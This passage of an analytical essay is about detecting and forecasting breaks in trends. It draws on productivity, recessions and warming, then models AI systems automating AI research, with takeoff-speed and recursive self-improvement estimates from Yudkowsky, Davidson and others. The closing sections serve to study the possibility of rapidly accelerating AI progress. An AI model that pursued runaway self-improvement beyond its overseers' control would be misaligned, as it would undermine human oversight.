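That calculation used revised data and parameters estimated from the whole period, including the boom. In their 2006 article, Kahn and Rich repeated it with the figures available each August. The model still detected the change within two years, before economists had reached a consensus. But Kahn and Rich already knew about the boom when they designed the model. The 2003 version also produced several false alarms in the decades after 1973, mostly when productivity surged at the end of a recession.

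A fairer test came in 2005, when slow growth in pay led the model to signal a return to low productivity growth. The government later revised its figures for pay growth upward, and by November 2006 the model's estimated probability of low growth was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm".

The warning now looks correct. A later post by Kahn on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, places the years after 2004 in the same low-growth state as 1973 to 1997. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning* (2025), which Kahn and Rich co-wrote, dates the slowdown to 2005 and says the model detected it within about two years. The first warning was based on incorrect pay figures, and correcting them caused the model to give the wrong result for a time.

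### Data revisions and hindsight

Productivity figures change a lot after publication because productivity growth is roughly the difference between two larger numbers, the growth in output and the growth in hours worked. If output grows by 3% and hours by 2%, productivity grows by about 1%. Revising output growth up by a tenth, to 3.3%, raises productivity growth by nearly a third. Statistical agencies also change their methods every few years and recalculate decades of data. METR did something similar when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and measured old models again.

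Estimates of a trend can change even when the data barely change. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) gives an example from total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. Official estimates of its growth in 2010 stayed near 3%. The Congressional Budget Office at first put trend growth for that year at 1.2%, evidently treating most of the growth as temporary, but in 2021 it raised its estimate to about 3%.

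Goto and colleagues measured how much each kind of new information improves an estimate of next year's productivity trend. If the variance of the error in the labour productivity estimate starts at 100, knowing the model's parameters exactly would reduce it to 97. The data for that year, including every later revision, reduce it to 67, and another 12 years of data reduce it to 26. For total factor productivity, the corresponding figures are 92, 78 and 36.

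So better first estimates would shorten the wait, but most of it would remain, because nobody can tell from one year's growth, however accurately measured, whether that growth will last.

### Has generative AI raised productivity growth?

US productivity has grown faster since about 2023, and economists have used the same methods to ask whether the trend has changed. The Cleveland Fed estimated a 41% probability of a high-growth state in early 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), using data up to the end of 2025, estimated 57% from labour productivity but 21% from total factor productivity. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) reports that St. Louis Fed staff estimated 25% using data for one more quarter, in which labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8%.

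These estimates differ partly because they come from different data and models. Labour productivity can rise when firms buy more equipment for each worker, while total factor productivity is meant to exclude that effect. Firms have been investing heavily in AI, so the gap between 57% and 21% is what we would expect if the investment came before any broader gain in efficiency.

The San Francisco Fed also ran its model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity gave the stronger signal of a boom, but neither showed clearly that one had begun. The figures for 2025 look similar. The similarity is weak evidence for another boom, because the surges after 1973 that did not last also looked promising at first.

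Even a confirmed break would not show that AI had caused it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a small group of industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that had adopted more AI tended to grow faster, but adoption explained little of the overall shift. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) finished most of their analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* in June. They judged that AI's effect on total productivity growth was still small and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI.

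The signs are stronger in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An effect concentrated in one sector is easy to miss in a national average. Another reason for delay, according to Musalem, is that firms have to spend on training, software and new procedures before they see most of the benefit, so measured productivity may even fall at first.

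### Recessions

Recognising a recession is a similar problem to recognising a break, although a recession is a temporary switch between regimes rather than a lasting break. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. The table shows how many months after each start or end the committee announced it.

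| Recession began | Months to announcement | Recession ended | Months to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The NBER committee that dates US recessions announced the start of the 1990 and 2020 recessions only after both had ended. The committee waits to avoid having to change its dates later. In 2008, the evidence was also mixed. Employment had fallen every month since December 2007, but the output figures available at the time showed growth in the spring. Output figures were unreliable even after the recession became obvious. The government first estimated that output shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revisions more than doubled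 that rate.

Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger (2008), in *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods*, tested whether a formal rule could be faster than the committee. Their best model combined monthly data on employment, industrial production, sales and personal income. They ran it on about 30 years of figures as first published, and it identified the turning points accurately with no false alarms. It was clearly faster than the committee at identifying the ends of recessions, but less so at identifying their beginnings.

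The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much simpler rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule would have signalled one in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the committee's announcement.

In July 2024, the rule signalled a recession again. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), which was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%. Sahm herself doubted that a recession had started. In past recessions, unemployment rose mainly because firms cut jobs, but in 2024 much of the rise came from immigrants and others who had entered the labour market and were still looking for work. Output kept growing through the rest of the year.

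Some economists took the signal more seriously. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) proposed a rule that combines unemployment with job vacancies. It had detected past recessions an average of 1.2 months after they began, compared with 2.6 months for Sahm's rule, and had a better historical record. It put the probability of a recession in July 2024 at 40%.

The Sahm rule is a reduced-form relationship, so it can fail for the reason Lucas gave, even though it is designed to detect change. Its threshold of 0.5 percentage points worked because past increases in unemployment had similar causes. Any monitor's false-alarm rate also comes from past data, so it may become inaccurate when something else in the economy changes.

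Monthly data helped these rules because employment falls quickly and fairly steadily in a recession. More frequent data would help much less with productivity. If each surprise permanently shifts the level of productivity, as in a random walk with drift, the precision of the estimated growth rate depends on how many years the data cover. Measuring four times as often gives four times as many observations, but each captures a quarter as much growth, with more noise relative to that growth. Similarly, frequent AI model releases shorten the delay in recognising a break if their scores scatter independently around a trend, but not if each model's gains and setbacks carry over to the next.

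### Global warming

Temperatures in 2023 broke records by a wide margin, and many people concluded that warming had sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) tested this by searching four global temperature records for changes in trend between 1850 and 2023. Most showed no change in the warming rate after the 1970s.

They also calculated that a recent increase in the warming rate would have to be at least 55% for their method to detect it. If the earlier rate was 0.2°C per decade, the new one would have to be about 0.31°C. Warming could therefore have sped up by 30% or 40% without the test detecting it. A negative result is much more useful when it is reported with a detection threshold like this, and analysts who find no break in an AI trend could calculate one too.

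Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reduced the noise first. Much of the year-to-year variation in temperature has three known natural causes. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperatures for a year or so. Large volcanic eruptions lower them, and the sun's output rises and falls slightly over about 11 years. In simplified form, their model is

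temperature = trend + a × El Niño + b × volcanoes + c × sun + remaining noise

with time lags because the climate takes some months to respond. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated a, b and c from past data, subtracted the three effects and tested what was left. They found a statistically significant acceleration, from just under 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015 to about 0.35°C since. The adjustment lowered the temperatures of 2023 and 2024, both affected by El Niño, so it did not create the acceleration by making recent years look hotter.

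Suppose annual temperatures scatter around a known trend by 0.1°C and the warming rate rises by 0.15°C per decade. By the delay formula from the previous section, the change takes almost 11 years to reach a z-score of 3. If removing the natural influences halves the scatter, it takes less than 7.

The two papers are compatible, since a change can be undetectable in the original data but detectable once the noise is reduced. How far to trust the adjustment remains in dispute. El Niño events differ, and if the method underestimates how much the latest one warmed the planet, some temporary heat stays in the data and makes the recent trend look steeper. The date is also uncertain. Vera-Valdés proved that break tests also respond to gradual steepening, so a break dated to 2015 doesn't mean that anything in particular happened that year.

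A forecaster could estimate how much a tenfold increase in training compute usually raises a model's score, subtract that effect from the AI trend and look for a break in the remainder. This is riskier than removing the noise that El Niño adds to the warming trend, because computing budgets may respond to AI progress itself. If AI research assistants lead to better products, and laboratories spend the extra revenue on chips, subtracting the effect of compute removes part of the acceleration. The remainder would still help to show whether algorithmic efficiency was improving faster, but it would understate how quickly models were becoming more capable.

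## How do forecasters make predictions when trends may break?

Confirming a break can take years, and forecasters have to publish numbers in the meantime. Economists have developed several methods that each limit the errors from some kinds of break, but most of them make forecasts less accurate when the trend has not changed.

### Which breaks ruin forecasts

Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that most large forecast failures happen because the average level or growth rate of a series shifts and the forecaster's model does not allow for it. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains why other changes harm forecasts less.

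Suppose a town uses 100 units of electricity on an average day, plus 2 more for every degree below the normal temperature. If the effect of cold doubles to 4 units per degree, the old equation forecasts too little use on cold days and too much on warm ones, and the errors cancel over time. If average use rises to 110 instead, the forecasts are typically 10 units too low every day until someone changes the equation. Leaving temperature out of the equation would make the forecasts less precise, but they would still be right on average as long as the climate stayed the same.

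A model can fail in this way even if it described the past perfectly. Models whose forecasts return to a series' old average do especially badly, because they keep predicting a recovery after growth has fallen permanently. For a trend line, the relevant average is the average gain per period, so a change in slope is one of the harmful breaks.

Unstable relationships are common in economics. *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (Stock and Watson, 1994) examined all 5,700 ways of using one of 76 monthly American series to help forecast another. One of the tests rejected stable coefficients in more than 70% of cases, compared with about 10% expected if every relationship had been stable.

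*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews later evidence. The Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation through the 1970s and then too much for two decades. Most models that had once forecast stock returns well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than simply predicting the historical average.

Rossi advises forecasters to monitor the accuracy of their forecasts instead of testing the model's coefficients for breaks, because either can change without the other. For example, changes in two coefficients might cancel out and leave accuracy the same, or forecasts might get worse only because the noise has grown.

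### Restarting from the latest observation

Suppose an index starts at 0, rises 15 points a year for three years and then rises 30 points a year. Half a year after the change, it stands at 60, and a forecaster wants to predict its value a year later, which will be 90. The forecaster knows the old trend line exactly, but each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The old line gives 67.5, which is 22.5 points too low. The simplest remedy is to keep the old slope but start from the latest measurement. This forecast averages 75, which is still 15 points too low, and it also includes the noise in the latest measurement. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight, is √(15² + 3²), or about 15.3.

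Forecasters can add their latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. For a trend line, this is equivalent to differencing, or forecasting the change in the series instead of its level.

A forecaster can also difference twice, which amounts to assuming that the latest gain will repeat. With measurements every half-year, the forecast for a year ahead is

latest + 2 × (latest − previous) = 3 × latest − 2 × previous

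This is right on average whatever the new pace is, but it multiplies the noise. The root-mean-square error is 3 × √(3² + 2²), or 10.8 points, which is smaller than the restarted line's error when the pace has doubled. If the new pace is only 18 points a year, the error is still 10.8 points, while the restarted line's error falls to 4.2. The restarted line is better whenever the new pace is below about 25 points a year.

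Castle and colleagues regard such corrections as insurance. They tested the corrections on British data by forecasting annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to 2011, and unemployment one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Model as fitted | With the latest error added |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, from its own past | 1.65 | 0.98 |
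| GDP growth, from past growth, inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment, from past unemployment and the gap between interest rates and growth | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, with a pull towards its long-run level | 1.08 | 1.37 |

The insurance improved forecasts of GDP, which fell by about 6% in the recession, but worsened forecasts of unemployment, because the old relationship held. In *Forecasting with Breaks*, Clements and Hendry (2006) had earlier forecast British unemployment after three major historical crises. Castle and colleagues re-examined two earlier periods in which unemployment had shifted, 1944–49 and 1975–80, and found that simple methods that adapt quickly did well.

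Adding the latest error to a forecast is risky if the latest measurement is wrong. A single high reading could be the start of a break or a mistake that someone will later correct. The forecaster should build on the reading in the first case and discount it in the second.

A few more readings help to tell the two apart, because the old trend line's errors keep growing after a slope change. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry wait for a run of growing errors in the same direction. They then correct each forecast for the recent errors, and later replace the corrections with a new trend.

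### How much of the past to use

After a break, the obvious approach is to throw away the older data and fit the model to the rest. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this often discards too much. Older data bias the forecast towards the old trend, but they also average out noise, and

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a forecaster has four yearly gains since a break, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and wants to estimate the new average gain. Averaging those four gains gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the break raised the average by 0.5, adding four gains from before it creates a bias of 0.25 but halves the variance, so the mean squared error falls to 0.19. If the break raised the average by 2, adding even one older gain increases the mean squared error to 0.36.

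Older data are therefore most useful when the break was small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the series was less noisy before the break than after it. In practice, the forecaster knows neither the date of the break nor its size. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of coping, including these:

- estimate the break date and use only later data
- try many starting dates and keep the one that would have forecast the most recent quarter of the data best
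- make a forecast from every possible starting date and average them.

In 5,000 simulations of each type of break, estimating the date of the break worked well for large breaks in the coefficients. For some small breaks, averaging over all starting dates did better because the estimated dates were unreliable. A method that calculated the ideal amount of older data to keep usually did slightly worse than discarding all of it, because the calculation depended on poor estimates of the break. When there was no break, the methods that ignored the estimated date raised mean squared error by 2% or 3%.

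A forecaster can give older observations gradually less weight instead of choosing a cutoff. If each observation counts 90% as much as the next one, an observation ten periods old counts about 35% as much as the latest. The updating rule that reproduced economists' productivity forecasts is a version of this method. Rossi reports that, under certain assumptions, such weights are best when a trend changes through many small steps. But if old conditions tend to return, a forecaster may do better to give data from a similar period long ago more weight than data from last year.

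### Averaging different forecasts

Forecasters can also average predictions from different methods, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to methods with smaller past errors. Equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat, partly because past errors don't reliably predict which method will do best next.

The table compares root-mean-square errors for the example index. The fitted lines use half-yearly measurements, of which the forecaster has eight.

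| Forecast for one year ahead | New pace 30 | New pace 18 | No break (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, known exactly | 22.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Line fitted to all eight measurements | 18.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Old slope from the latest measurement | 15.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Line fitted to the last three measurements | 11.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Line through the last two measurements | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Average of the restarted line and the two-point line | 10.1 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

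The errors are measured against the true trend, so they exclude noise in the future measurement. No method is best in every column. When the pace doubles, the average does slightly better than either line alone, because it is less biased than the restarted line, which forecasts too low, and less noisy than the two-point line, which has no bias. When the pace changes little or not at all, the average is clearly worse than the restarted line.

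The latest measurement is of limited help in choosing between the columns. On average, it lies 7.5 points above the old line if the pace is 30 and 1.5 points above if the pace is 18. With noise of 3 points, a forecaster who picks the pace whose average is closer to the measurement will be wrong about one time in six. If the forecaster waits another half-year, the last three measurements will all lie on the new trend, and a line through them will have an error of 6.6 points whatever the new pace is.

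Averages can also include methods that a break has ruined. In the British tests, an average of 12 methods had an error of 1.16 points for annual GDP growth. That was much lower than the errors of most of the uncorrected models, but the average never ranked first or second.

### Letting the trend move

A forecaster can model the change in a trend instead of treating it as a nuisance, as the methods so far do. For example, Cooley and Prescott recommended letting the coefficients take small random steps. If the assumed steps are too large, the estimated slope will follow noise in the data. Stock and Watson compared 16 forecasting methods on data from 1979 to 1993, and the methods that allowed the largest steps were rarely the most accurate. Refitting a constant-coefficient model every month on all the data so far was usually the best method or close to it, even though most of the relationships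 had failed the stability tests.

Some of this apparent drift may occur because a small model's coefficients pick up the effects of variables the model leaves out. Rossi describes a study of inflation forecasts that fits this explanation, in which models needed fewer predictors once their coefficients could change.

If a trend switches between a few recurring states, a model in which it moves by a small step each period describes it poorly. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a switching model for such trends, and Kahn and Rich later used a model of this kind for productivity growth. Hamilton's model estimates which state the series is in and how likely each state is to continue.

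Suppose an index alternates between a slow state, in which it grows 15 points a year, and a fast state, in which it grows 30. Each state has a 90% chance of continuing for another half-year, and recent data suggest an 80% chance that the index is now in the fast state. The chance of being in the fast state is then 74% in the next half-year and 69% in the one after, so the forecast for the coming year is a gain of about 26 points. Further ahead, the forecast approaches the average of the two growth rates, 22.5 points a year.

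Hamilton's method identified alternating states in American output after the Second World War that resembled expansions and recessions, with a typical recession permanently lowering output by 3%. It has been less impressive as a forecasting tool. *Business-Cycle Analysis With a Markov-Switching Model* (Goodwin, 1993) applied it to eight economies and found only marginal improvements over models without switching.

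The estimates can also be fragile. Boldin, in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model*, used revised data and obtained results similar to Hamilton's only with the original years and particular starting values. With more years of data, that solution disappeared. A switching model also cannot account for a new state. If the index above starts to gain 60 points a year, a model with only 15-point and 30-point states will classify this as the fast state and forecast a gain of at most 30 points a year.

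### Giving future breaks a probability

All the forecasts above that estimate a new slope, except the switching model's, assume that the slope will last. But a series that has broken several times will probably break again. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) presents a model that includes future breaks similar in size and timing to past ones.

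One model divides a series into periods with different coefficients. It treats each set of coefficients as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the periods so far. It also estimates the chance that the current period will end. Its forecast is an average over futures with no breaks, one break or more, weighted by their probabilities. After each break in these futures, the model draws new coefficients from the common distribution.

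They tried this on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, a form of government debt. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, or about one every eight years. If breaks arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be about 45%. Assuming no break would therefore be reasonable when forecasting next month, but much less so when forecasting five years ahead.

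From the end of 1997, they forecast the rate for each of the following 60 months. The model that allowed for breaks had a root-mean-square error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for methods that fitted one model to all the data, to the latest five years, or with less weight on older data. In 2001 and 2002, when interest rates fell sharply, the actual rate was outside the central 90% of the no-break forecast about two thirds of the time, but never outside the central 90% of the forecast that allowed for breaks. This is encouraging, but the 60 errors are far from independent because they come from one series and one starting date.

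The method is also limited by how many past breaks the data contain. Six breaks provide some evidence of how much coefficients usually change, but with only one or two, the forecast for the period after the next break depends mostly on the forecaster's initial assumptions.

A forecast that allows for breaks needs to give the probabilities of different outcomes as well as an average. If the index has an 80% chance of gaining 15 points next year and a 20% chance of gaining 30, the average forecast is a gain of 18, which neither outcome would produce. Someone who has to prepare for a 30-point gain needs to know that it has a 20% chance of happening.

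### Breaks without a precedent

These methods either adapt after a break has begun or rely on future breaks resembling past ones. Just before the example index doubled its pace, every method in the table would have forecast, on average, a gain of 15 points for the next year, but the index gained 30. Better weights or a different window would not have prevented this error, because the data up to then contained no sign of the new pace.

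To forecast such a break, a forecaster needs information from outside the series. Castle and colleagues set demanding conditions: the break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, and the forecaster needs a model that uses it, a way to choose that model, and a result accurate enough to be useful. They distinguish the ordinary forces that move a series from "break drivers" such as new laws, wars and natural disasters, which standard economic data may not capture. They report that even once a break is under way, modelling its course is not much better than the simple corrections, because the forecaster has to assume its shape.

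Outside knowledge can also make a forecast worse. In the toy model of AI progress, a forecaster who expects new AI assistants to double researchers' effective labour can predict a steeper slope before it appears in the data. If the assistants raise effective labour by only 5%, extending the old trend line would have given a better forecast.

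## Would AI systems doing AI research be a break of the kind Lucas described?

A forecaster can predict a break before it appears in the data only with a model of what produces the progress. In the simplest economic model of research, handing the work to AI systems steepens the trend even if nothing about research itself changes. How much it steepens depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

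### A research production function

Growth economists often treat research as a kind of production, in which labour and equipment go in and improvements come out. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency, L research labour and C computing power. Leaving out a constant, a common version gives the growth rate of A as

g_A = A^(−β) · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ

The part in brackets is research effort. α is the weight of labour relative to compute. With α = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises effort by 41%. λ (unrelated to the policy parameters in Lucas's equations) measures how well extra effort turns into extra progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once A has doubled.

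Efficiency grows steadily when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. Difficulty pulls the growth rate down by a proportion β·g_A each year, and effort pushes it up by λ(α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C), where g_L and g_C are the growth rates of labour and compute. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ(α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C)/β

Let λ and β be 1, α be 0.5, g_L be 0.3 a year and g_C be 1. Then g_A is 0.65, and efficiency nearly doubles every year. On a logarithmic chart, a forecaster sees a straight line with a slope of 0.65.

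If AI systems take over the labour, the number of researchers no longer depends on hiring. A laboratory can run more AI researchers if it has more compute or if its algorithms use compute more efficiently, so L grows in proportion to A·C. That makes g_L equal to g_A + g_C, and the steady growth rate becomes

g_A = λ·g_C/(β − λα)

In the example, this is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2.0. Efficiency now grows more than sevenfold a year and doubles in about 4 months instead of about 13, even though α, β and λ are unchanged and compute grows no faster than before.

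If β ≤ λα, there is no steady growth rate. Each gain in efficiency adds enough AI labour to overcome the extra difficulty of the next one, and the growth rate keeps rising as long as compute keeps increasing.

The tripling in the example is less extreme, because β is twice λα. If compute stopped growing, the AI researchers would make progress more and more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for a speed-up that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as compute and human labour. A trend can therefore break without self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration.

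### A gradual change

The two formulas give the rate at which growth settles, but not how long it takes to get there. Even if AI replaced the whole research staff overnight and initially supplied the same amount of labour, growth would rise from 0.65 to only 1.13 after one year and 1.56 after two, because the AI workforce takes time to expand.

A gradual takeover is more realistic. The table starts when AI supplies 1% of research labour. Under its assumptions, human labour keeps growing at 0.3 a year, AI labour grows with A·C, and either can do any task.

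| Years | AI share of research labour | Growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.32 |
| 6 | 99% | 1.66 |

By the third year, AI does more than a third of the work, but the growth rate has risen by only 17%. In the earlier detection example, even a sudden speed-up of 20% took about 20 months to confirm. The growth rate in the table does not double until AI does about 95% of the labour. So a trend line that still looks straight is weak evidence that automation has no effect, and a forecaster would learn more from AI's share of the work.

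### Yudkowsky and Davidson

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applied the Lucas critique to this problem. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He asked why chips would still improve at the same pace if minds that powerful were designing them. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the designers' ability.

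Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence. For growth to stay at 0.65 in the production function example, β would have to jump from 1 to about 2.04 just as AI took over the research.

Yudkowsky also made an equally naive forecast in the other direction. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers themselves then run on the computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This assumes β = 0, meaning that chips never get harder to improve, although Yudkowsky noted that Intel had spent exponentially more on each generation. He did not believe the forecast's number, but he did think progress would speed up.

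The economist Robin Hanson objected to this style of reasoning. Hanson argued that anyone can invent quantities like "difficulty" and "knowledge", and that we should use them to forecast the distant future only after they have proved useful on things we can observe. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that people who argue this way all choose different precedents and get different answers. But he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

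Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the argument into a simulation that estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. Davidson's best guess was that AI capable of full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as AI at the 20% threshold.

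Crossing that gap took about 12 years in the best-guess scenario with human investment alone. It took about 5 years when AI also did a growing share of the research on software and chips, and of other work in the economy. When Davidson varied the assumptions over ranges of a thousandfold or more, the median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

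Part of this speed-up comes from compute, which grows at a fixed rate in the worked example. If better chips and bigger budgets raised g_C from 1 to 1.5, efficiency growth with AI researchers would settle at 3.0 instead of 2.0. On the other hand, Davidson's model leaves out delays in deploying AI and does not treat training data as an input.

### A changed engine

AI systems doing AI research would only partly be a break of the kind Lucas described. His breaks came from changed expectations, but when AI takes over research, the trend in AI progress can break even if nobody's expectations change. This is closer to Haavelmo's example of a car, where the measured relationship between throttle and speed stops holding once somebody alters a part.

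That makes the forecaster's job easier in one respect. Lucas's forecaster has to work out how millions of people will interpret a new policy, whereas a forecaster who knows the production function can calculate the new growth rate with a line of algebra. But this works only if α, β and λ stay the same when AI systems do the research instead of people.

AI systems may not be equivalent to extra human researchers. Thousands of copies of one model might all pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. Yudkowsky argued that faster and better-designed minds achieve much more than a larger number of ordinary ones. If he is right, counting AI labour as extra people understates its contribution. Cunningham and colleagues do not choose a formula for how people, AI capabilities and compute combine. They think it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from humans, and that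 we understand both poorly.

Even if the parameters are invariant, we cannot infer them from past growth alone. All four rows in this table have λ = 1 and the same growth in labour and compute as before.

| α | β | Growth with human researchers | Growth with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | rises without limit |

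Even with perfect data from the human era, a forecaster could not tell which row describes the world, just as an economist with data from only one policy could not tell Sargent's two equations apart. The break could speed up progress by about a third or lead to runaway acceleration. Researchers need evidence on how much labour contributes relative to compute to narrow this range.

### Can labour replace compute?

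The production function above also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ were 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead laboratories to use 2% more compute per worker.

σ matters enormously when AI labour becomes plentiful. If a laboratory has 100 times as much labour and the same compute, and the two inputs start with equal weight, research effort increases

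- 30-fold if σ is 2
- 10-fold if σ is 1
- less than 2-fold if σ is 0.5, however much more labour arrives.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when efficiency would grow explosively with compute held fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is β < λ. If σ is 1, it is β < λα, the same boundary as before except in the case of exact equality. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A grows. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

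One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, so labour and compute looked easy to substitute for each other.

A second version of the estimate replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. This may be the relevant input, because testing an idea at realistic scale uses more compute as the largest models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

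The two versions disagree because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a single frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories were spending a growing share of their money on compute. That looks like switching to a cheaper input if the analyst uses the price of raw compute, but like paying more for an indispensable input if the analyst uses the price of a frontier experiment.

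Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

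If the second version is closer to the truth, the original production function isn't structural, because it shifts whenever laboratories decide to train larger models. As frontier models get bigger, the same amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments. A laboratory that stopped scaling up could run more useful experiments with its existing compute than if it had continued.

### What would make an acceleration fizzle

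Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could speed up research only temporarily. AI may improve only some of the steps in training a model. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for the second step by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 to 55 and efficiency rises by 82%. Another tenfold cut brings the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. Progress then depends on the first step, where AI has not helped. An improvement can also have a natural ceiling. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

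Over the long run, such a growth spurt would amount to a level shift instead of a slope change.

In METR's tests, AI agents had quickly diminishing returns when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Paying people kept producing gains, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This is one narrow task with 2026 models, and its easiest improvements may have been unusually easy to exhaust.

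Shortages could also limit the effect. AI may lack the judgement to choose good research directions, which would leave human labour as the bottleneck. Laboratories may run short of high-quality data or of compute for experiments. Local opposition to data centres makes a compute shortage more likely. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

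A compute slowdown could hide the break. If g_C fell from 1 to 0.325 in the worked example just as AI took over the research, growth in efficiency would settle at 0.65, the same rate as before, so extrapolating the old trend would give the right forecast. But if humans had kept doing the research, growth would have fallen to 0.31, about half the rate with AI.

More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data and raises g_C. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through research, because it involves raising money and building data centres.

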